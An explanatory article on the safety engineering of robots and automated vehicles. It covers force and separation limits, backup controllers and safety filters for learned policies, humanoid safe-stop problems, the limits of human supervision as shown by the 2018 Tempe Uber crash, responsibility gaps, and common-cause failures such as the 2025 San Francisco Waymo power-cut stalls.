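The oldest limit in factories is a fence with a switch on the gate. Where people have to reach in, for example to load parts, engineers can replace one side of the fence with a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers an automatic protective stop when something interrupts it. An emergency stop is only a supplement, because it depends on somebody pressing a button in time. After either kind of stop, the robot should stay still until a person resets it. This rule might have saved the worker who was clearing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again.

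Other robots may touch people as long as they do it gently. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. The energy of the impact must not exceed what the body part can absorb at the permitted force:

½μv² ≤ F²/2k, so v ≤ F/√(μk)

Here v is the robot's speed towards the person, F is the permitted force, and k is the stiffness of the body part. μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part (their product divided by their sum). As an invented example, suppose a 10 kg arm may hit a 40 kg torso with at most 100 newtons, and the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. Then μ is 8 kg and the arm may move at no more than 0.22 m/s, far below walking speed.

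Even a slow arm can crush a hand against a table, because the hand can't move away. ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robot installations, therefore treats clamping separately from brief contact. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be suitable for sharing with people, since even a low-force arm is dangerous if it holds a knife. The companion standard for the robots themselves relaxes the control requirements for very weak ones, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, but most industrial robots belong in the stricter class.

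### The separation distance

If a robot must not touch anyone while it moves, it has to stop before the person reaches it. The separation distance adds up everything that can close the gap in the meantime:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

The person approaches at speed v_h during the robot's reaction time T_r and its braking time T_s. The robot approaches at speed v_r while it reacts, then covers the distance B while it brakes. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

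*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a single margin of 0.25 metres. These values give the following sum.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.8) = 1.52 m |
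| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| Margin | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 1.48 m | 2.87 m |

At 1 m/s, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. Parma and colleagues also give a formula for the highest speed allowed at a given distance. At 1.48 metres it gives exactly 1 m/s, which agrees with the first calculation.

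The sum comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, and *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the same terms. In 2025 ISO moved most of that specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2. The separation distance has its own annex there, which binds anyone who claims to meet the standard, though the law may or may not require makers to meet it. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover consumer products, service robots, or medical and military uses.

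The required distance is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. In an example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the brakes weaken and the position readings become less certain. The required distance rises by almost a metre, to about 2.86 metres, mostly because of the weaker brakes. A robot that stays 2 metres away, which was enough before, is now about 0.86 metres too close.

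People can also move faster than the formula assumes. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.65 metres in the 0.55 seconds that the slower robot in the table needs to react and stop. If they start 1.48 metres away, they'll hit the arm while it is still moving.

Longer distances slow production. To avoid constant stops, engineers often use a laser scanner with two zones, as in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026). The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recalculates the stop zone around each part of the arm every tenth of a second. Production still took 11% longer than it would have without interventions.

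### Switching to a backup

A protective stop is a simple case of the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s with three parts. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. A much simpler backup controller has passed verification. A monitor decides which of the two drives the motors. The backup only has to bring the robot to a safe state, for instance by braking, so it doesn't have to be good at the task.

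The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at up to 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², and has a monitor that checks ten times a second. At top speed the robot needs 1 metre to stop and can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch if a wall is less than 1.2 metres ahead. A bad decision by the learned controller then delays the robot instead of causing a collision, provided the distance reading is right and the controller cannot disable the monitor.

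However, the monitor also switches when nothing is wrong. In a warehouse with tight corners, the robot might brake at every one, even if the learned controller was about to turn.

### Correcting the command

A control barrier function is less abrupt. The learned controller keeps driving, and a safety filter (a separate component that checks each command and changes or blocks it if it is unsafe) alters the command only as much as necessary. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter keeps h(x) ≥ 0 by requiring:

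dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is how fast the safety margin changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may use it up. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all.

For example, suppose a robot is 1.5 metres from a person and must stay at least 0.5 metres away, so h is 1 metre. If the person stands still, h shrinks at the robot's approach speed v. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ 1 m/s. If the learned controller commands 2 m/s, the filter cuts it to 1 m/s. The cap falls to 0.5 m/s when the robot is 1 metre away and to zero at 0.5 metres.

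If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, however, the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s, because the gap is allowed to shrink at no more than 1 m/s. The example assumes the robot can change speed instantly. Parma and colleagues avoid that assumption by basing h on the smallest distance that would occur if the robot braked as hard as it could, rather than on the current distance. If no command meets every constraint, their controller brakes at maximum force.

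In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, researchers compared barrier functions with a conventional limiter that could slow the arm but not move it off its path. The conventional limiter cut the arm to 15% of its planned speed on average, and the arm finished only 41 laps. With a barrier filter that let it swerve, the arm finished 994 laps but strayed far from its path, where it might hit something else. A third version confined the arm to a tube around the path, which reduced the average deviation by 63% compared with free swerving.

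Engineers can add such filters to vision-language-action models without retraining them. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) filtered the commands of π0.5 to protect the whole arm and whatever it was holding. On a simulated benchmark, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, though about one run in eleven still had a collision. The robot also completed more tasks.

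Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%, with no significant change in task success. The share of runs in which the robot actually touched the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

A safety filter can also make a learned policy less reliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter that pushes the arm off its usual path may take it into situations that were rare in training, so the filter itself causes distribution shift. Braking along the original path avoids this, but it doesn't help if something is blocking that path. The paper's own remedy is to train the policy on demonstrations that complete the task along several different paths.

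### A shield on a real robot

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (June 2026), Corsi, Kim and Fox tested a design that makes part of the learned policy small enough to verify. A large model condenses the instruction, and in some versions camera images, into a short list of numbers. A tiny neural network with two layers of 32 units uses that list and eleven distances from a laser scanner to choose whether to turn left, turn right or go forward. Five rules define which choices are unsafe. For example, the robot must not go forward if the middle beams measure less than 0.2 metres.

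A verification program checked the tiny network over its range of possible inputs, including any numbers the large model could supply. For the real robot, it certified 77.1% of that range as safe. The certification is probabilistic, with settings chosen to give 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified range is wrongly certified. In the remaining 22.9%, a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces the unsafe ones. The large model is unverified, so it could still send the robot to the wrong place, even if the robot drives there safely.

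The team then had a wheeled robot drive to one of three areas marked on the floor of a 2.5 by 1.8 metre space. It succeeded in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1%) both with and without the shield. It collided in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8%) without the shield and in none with it.

If each condition had 18 episodes and the shield made no difference, all five collisions would happen without the shield only about 2% of the time. So the shield very probably helped. But the sample is too small to show how rare collisions are with the shield. A robot that collides in 15% of its episodes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 18 without a collision. The equal success rates could also be a coincidence. In simulation, the shield lowered the success rate of a version built on a vision-language-action model from 80.1% to 68.2%.

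### What a filter misses

Corsi and colleagues write that the guarantees hold on the real robot as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated. But even a calibrated sensor has gaps. The eleven beams cover only the half-circle in front of the robot and are spaced 18 degrees apart. At a distance of 0.2 metres, neighbouring beams are about 6 centimetres apart, which is enough for a chair leg to fit between them.

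Missing readings are an even bigger problem. When a beam returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance, 3 metres. A surface that reflects the laser poorly, such as a glass door, can therefore count as open floor, and the shield will let the robot drive into it. Treating missing readings as obstacles would be safer, but the robot would then stop whenever a reading dropped out.

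Engineers can keep adding filters, but these cover only the hazards that somebody has thought of and written down. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup that a robot shouldn't put near the edge of a table. Distance readings don't show that the cup is glass. In battery recycling, a metal tool may safely touch one terminal but can cause a short circuit if it touches both. A general collision filter wouldn't work, because the robot has to touch the battery. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) describes a filter for this one hazard, based on the geometry of the work area.

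### When stopping is dangerous

The last resort in most of these designs is to stop the robot. Engineers can stop an ordinary factory arm by cutting its power, and they can calculate how reliable that stop is. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite a reference design from their employer, Siemens, in which two switches cut the power. The chain from the emergency-stop button to the switches has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours.

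A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power. To stand still safely, it needs working sensors, software and motors, any of which may have just failed. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". To locate it, they put a light curtain and an emergency stop around a Unitree G1, the same model as the humanoid in the Xinjiang video, while it carried small cubes along a conveyor. Established methods can rate every part of the chain up to where the stop signal leaves the safety controller. No such rating exists for the robot's balancing software or for the ordinary onboard computer that receives the signal.

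The G1 took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. If a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put the foot down first, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. The team estimated a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds for the whole chain. A person walks 1.76 metres in that time, so the light curtain has to be at least that far from the robot before any margins are added, and further away if the robot might be walking towards the curtain.

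The team also cut the wireless connection in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, though stopping took up to 1.3 seconds. The result is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out a fall rate of one in five stops.

Some researchers apply the Simplex idea to this problem. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a neural network to judge whether the robot's fallback controller could still bring it to a stable position. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a second fallback for when a stop no longer seems possible. The motors then only damp the robot's movement as it falls. In simulation, the G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500. Those states came from recorded human movements, not from a factory floor. Because the monitors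 are neural networks, these designs lose some of the simplicity that made Simplex easy to verify.

### Standards for robots that balance

ISO's committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced. A second part will cover how to install them for particular jobs. ISO started work on the standard in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. A Wall Street Journal report, republished in the Indian newspaper Mint, likewise gives mid-2028 as the date by which ISO expects to publish.

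The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. So it would not have applied to the robot that kicked a child at a tourist attraction. Some companies plan to sell humanoids for homes, where other standards apply.

Novanta describes the main difficulty as writing rules clear enough to ensure safety without prescribing technology that will soon be out of date. Rules could instead specify what a robot must achieve in a test. A study group at the engineering association IEEE has proposed standard measures of stability and tests of how robots respond to a fall, according to The Robot Report. Research may not be much help in writing the other rules. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while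 fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity.

Makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one whom a humanoid had seriously injured or killed. But few humanoids work near people so far, and some models now weigh almost 90 kg. In the meantime, companies have come up with their own solutions:

- Agility keeps its robots inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. This is the old factory fence, and it works for the same reason, but it gives up the main advantage of a humanoid, which is that it can work where people do.
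- Dexmate puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. The low centre of mass makes a fall much less likely, but the robot can't climb stairs.
- Neura's 80 kg humanoid is designed to fold in on itself if it can't recover its balance. This should make the area of danger smaller, but it doesn't protect someone who is right next to the robot.
- Nvidia sells a safety system that analyses sensor data and stops the robot when conditions become unsafe.

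Nvidia's Amit Goel says that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and share a lot of context. This could prevent many unnecessary stops, since a safety system with more information can better distinguish a person reaching for the robot from one walking past. But it also makes the safety system more complex and more dependent on the software it is meant to limit. If both use the same faulty camera image, the safety system may fail to stop the resulting mistake.

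Cobot, which makes wheeled robots for hospitals and factories, takes a simpler approach. Its robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. If the motors are too weak to move faster or grip harder, those limits will hold even when the software fails.

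## People as supervisors of machines that act alone

Built-in limits do not prevent every hazard, so many robot makers add a person who watches the machine do the routine work and steps in when something goes wrong. But watching a machine that almost always works is hard, and people tend to do it badly.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained the problem using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

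Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long time watching a computer control the process, the experienced operator may control it like a beginner again. People usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than normal.

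Supervisors need to know what the machine has been doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

Bainbridge also cites research in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

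Feedback control can hide a fault. Suppose a bearing slowly wears out in a wheeled robot whose controller has an integral term. The controller supplies more and more power to make up for the added friction, so the speed display still reads 1 m/s. The supervisor sees nothing wrong until the motor reaches its limit and the robot slows down. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

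She also suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot prepare them for faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies as well. The most reliable systems may need the most training, even if they were bought to save labour, because their operators get the least practice at work.

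### Experiments in which the automation fails

Psychologists have tested Bainbridge's argument by making automation fail on purpose. In one experiment, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. After the program failed, people took longer to make decisions, which was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. The researchers thought this was most likely because participants had switched from actively working on the problem to passively following it. The results depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

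*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a similar experiment with 30 people. They recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the task for them.

A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation and −1 if it gets worse every time. For routine work, the average was +0.51 across 16 experiments. When people had to resume the work by hand after a breakdown, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments. Five of the nine found that more automation made recovery worse, three found little or no effect, and one found a modest improvement.

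The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two provided data on performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the team that did the meta-analysis. The average correlation with that performance was −0.90. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but two experiments are too few to settle where a designer should stop automating.

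One of the 18 experiments involved a robot. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations. More automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload, but they became less aware of the situation.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and a few weeks of real work might change how they respond. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. This is a good reason not to apply the correlations directly to a control room or a fleet of robots. But it doesn't make supervision any easier, since a complex workplace can fail in ways its operators have never practised.

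Research on cars is less consistent, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to carry out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on. Some also found that supervising the system imposed about the same mental workload as driving by hand. If so, drivers would be giving up practice without getting much rest.

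### Five seconds at 30 m/s

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when it comes to something it can't handle. If the driver needs 5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, the car travels:

30 × 5 = 150 m

The car then has to stop, and braking hard, at 7 m/s², takes another 30² / (2 × 7), or about 64 metres. So the system has to detect the problem and sound the alarm at least 214 metres away. If it detects a stopped lorry at 120 metres, the car will hit the lorry before the driver has taken control.

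At SAE Level 3, where the driver needn't watch the road, the manufacturer has to make sure that the car warns the driver early enough to take over. A Level 2 car may give no warning.

The 5 seconds are only an example. A driver who is already watching might brake within one or two seconds, while one who was asleep could need far longer. Grabbing the wheel also takes less time than understanding the traffic, so a driver can take over quickly but still do it badly.

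Bainbridge had a sensible rule for when to rely on a human supervisor. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes after a fault, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

### The collision in Tempe

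On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timeline below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
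|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car kept going at about 44 mph (20 m/s) |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | The software predicted no collision |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | The software predicted no collision |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software suppressed emergency braking for one second, without an alarm |
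| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It often treated her as a stationary object even though she had been walking across the road for several seconds. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

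Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. If a crash was still unavoidable within the system's braking limits, the car would slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

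This choice probably mattered a lot. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², the software's limit, could not have stopped it in time. But if the brakes had responded immediately, the car would have hit her at about 8 m/s instead of 17 m/s. In practice the impact speed would have been somewhat higher than 8 m/s, because braking force takes time to build up and Uber's software limited how quickly it could increase.

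Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car had no way to resolve conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Still, Uber had removed a simple safeguard and was relying on a person instead.

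The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. About 6 seconds before the crash, the operator looked down again, and looked up about a second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

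An earlier alarm might not have been enough for this operator. When the radar first detected the woman, she was about 107 metres from the car, which would travel 99 metres in 5 seconds. A distracted person who needed those 5 seconds to take over would have had about 8 metres left to brake.

The investigators called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The half-hour limit on attention doesn't explain this case, because the streaming began before the car reached a public road. A more plausible explanation is that many uneventful trips had made watching seem unnecessary. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

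Uber also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried a second person who took notes on what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to expect others were too.

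### One person, many robots

A safety driver supervises one machine, which saves no labour. The savings come when one person looks after several. Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it as:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before it needs help, and interaction time is how long the help takes. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can help nine others in those nine minutes. The fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can supervise, is therefore 9 / 1 + 1 = 10.

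This requires perfect timing, however. Suppose instead that the robots need help at random moments, and that both times vary widely around the same averages. A standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of about two minutes with ten robots, and about half a minute with five. A two-minute wait is dangerous for a car stopped on a railway crossing, though it hardly matters for a warehouse robot stopped in an empty aisle. The waits are much longer if a shared fault makes many robots call at once.

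Interaction time also has to include the time spent understanding the situation. If the operator needs two minutes to work out what a robot has been doing before giving one minute of help, the fan-out falls from ten to four. An operator who switches between ten robots will probably also know less about each than someone who has been watching only one.

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who help when a car's software can't determine how to proceed. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars received this help for 2% to 4% of the time they were driving. That implies a theoretical fan-out of 25 to 50, but Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which left some spare capacity for simultaneous calls. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some of those cars would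 have been parked or charging, so each assistant probably covered fewer.

Waymo says that its assistants respond to requests from the car, for instance about how to get around a closed road, while the car still drives itself. This avoids much of Bainbridge's problem, because nobody has to watch a screen for a rare failure. A delay in the connection also matters less if the car can wait safely for a response.

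Remote assistance only works if the car detects that it needs help. The software in the Tempe crash did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late for a remote assistant to help. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had misclassified the crash. A low rate of calls for help can therefore mean that the cars rarely have problems, or that they often fail to detect them. To find out which, a company has to review trips on which the car didn't call.

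### Who is responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame when a learning machine causes harm, a problem he called the responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person had enough knowledge and control to prevent what happened. But if a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its programmer and operator may be unable to predict what it will do.

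Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for a decision neither of them made or could control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense.

One objection is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict exactly how it will turn out. Someone who lets a dangerous dog run loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, although they didn't choose which child. Similarly, a company that sells a robot with a learned policy can foresee that the robot will sometimes fail. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If a developer tested the robot carefully, warned buyers about its limits and still couldn't have foreseen a particular accident, there may be no one who deserves blame for it. Somebody may still have to pay compensation,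 but that is a question for liability law.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board doesn't assign legal fault. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

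The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her case studies, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, show that this happens, but not how often.

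The Tempe case fits her description only in part. The operator's job was to watch the road, and they can fairly be blamed for choosing to watch a show instead. But Uber designed a job that people are known to do badly, removed the second operator and rarely checked the recordings. Punishing only the operator gives other companies little reason to design the job better.

### Meaningful human control

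Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a reply to the responsibility gap in 2018. They argued that people can keep meaningful human control over an autonomous system without approving or watching each of its actions, as long as the system meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
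- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The idea came from the debate about autonomous weapons, but it also applies to cars. Uber's system failed the tracking condition because its software had no way to respond to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, even though a person in the road is an obvious reason to slow down. It probably failed the tracing condition too. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training but could not judge the software's design, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager to assess the risk of testing it on public roads.

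Asking whether a system is under meaningful human control is more useful than asking whether a human was in or on the loop. The car in the Tempe crash had a human on the loop, with a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but it was still not under meaningful control. A well-designed emergency brake can be under meaningful control even though nobody approves each use.

The conditions are hard to measure, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't give a threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the right reasons, and people disagree about which reasons those are. A passenger may want a smooth ride, while a pedestrian wants the car to brake whenever there is any doubt. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a responsible manager who has no power to stop a launch. An inspector would have to check whether that manager has the knowledge, time and authority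 to change the system.

Uber's changes after the crash show some of what it takes to meet the conditions. It put two people back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. It created an independent safety department. The software no longer suppresses emergency braking, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also reduced the top speed in its tests from 45 to 25 mph, which cut the distance a car would travel during a five-second takeover from 101 metres to 56.

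## Failures and attacks that reach many robots at once

One person can supervise ten robots if they need help at different times. But robots from the same maker usually run the same software, and one fault in it can stop all ten at once. Engineers call a fault that disables several machines or safeguards together a common-cause failure.

### The same average, a different risk

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots and each fails on average one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day. If they all have the same cause, the whole fleet fails on the same day, about once every 2.7 years. The long-run average is one failure a day in both cases.

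Robots failing together are much harder to deal with than robots failing independently. A crew that can recover five robots a day would face more than five independent failures on only about one day in 1,700. If all 1,000 robots failed at once, the same crew would need 200 days to recover them. Each failure can also do more harm, because a hundred stopped cars can block every route an ambulance might take, rather than just one lane.

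Shared faults are also harder to discover in advance. Over 100 days, 1,000 robots with independent failures would break down about 100 times. If the failures had a shared cause, there would be a 90% chance that no robot would break down. The company could point to 100,000 robot-days without a failure, but it would have only 100 days of evidence about a fault of this kind. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of how far self-driving cars must drive to prove their safety assumed that deaths occur independently. A fleet's total mileage therefore overstates the evidence about faults that would affect every car at once.

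### Why a second safeguard may not help

Engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. If each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Joint failures are much more frequent when a common cause can disable both safeguards. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* credits the nuclear industry with leading the work on this problem, starting with a 1975 reactor safety study.

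The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the effect. If p is the chance that one safeguard fails when needed, and β is the share of its failures that come from a shared cause, the chance that two safeguards fail together is:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second about 1 in a million. The safeguards therefore fail together about 51 times in a million demands, compared with once if they had no shared causes of failure. The table gives the result for other values of β.

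| β | Two safeguards: joint failures per million demands | Three safeguards: joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 5 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

A third safeguard of the same kind barely helps unless β is zero. It is usually better to lower β by making the two existing safeguards less alike. According to the safety consultancy exida, the ranges for β in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, are 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every safeguard, whereas a real one might leave one of three working.

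With identical software, β can be far higher. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) explains that a common-cause failure needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that makes the components fail at the same time. Two copies of a program have the same bugs. If they also receive the same camera image, they will normally make the same mistake, so β for software faults in such a pair is close to 100%.

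The robots in a fleet have the same bugs, but they normally encounter different situations, so they fail at different times. They fail together when something affects them all at once, such as a faulty update, a lost connection to a central server or a power cut.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for an answer before going.

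In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

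A harmless queue can quickly become serious. Suppose 70 assistants, roughly the number Waymo has on duty for its whole fleet, each take one minute to handle a request. At 60 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 80, the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for more than four minutes. The stopped cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants treat each car separately.

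Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some were due to ordinary traffic. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the stops were.

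*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

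The hotline was the backup for cars that remote assistants couldn't get moving. But Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline, so both safeguards failed from the same cause. Waymo's Sam Cooper admitted at a city hearing that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

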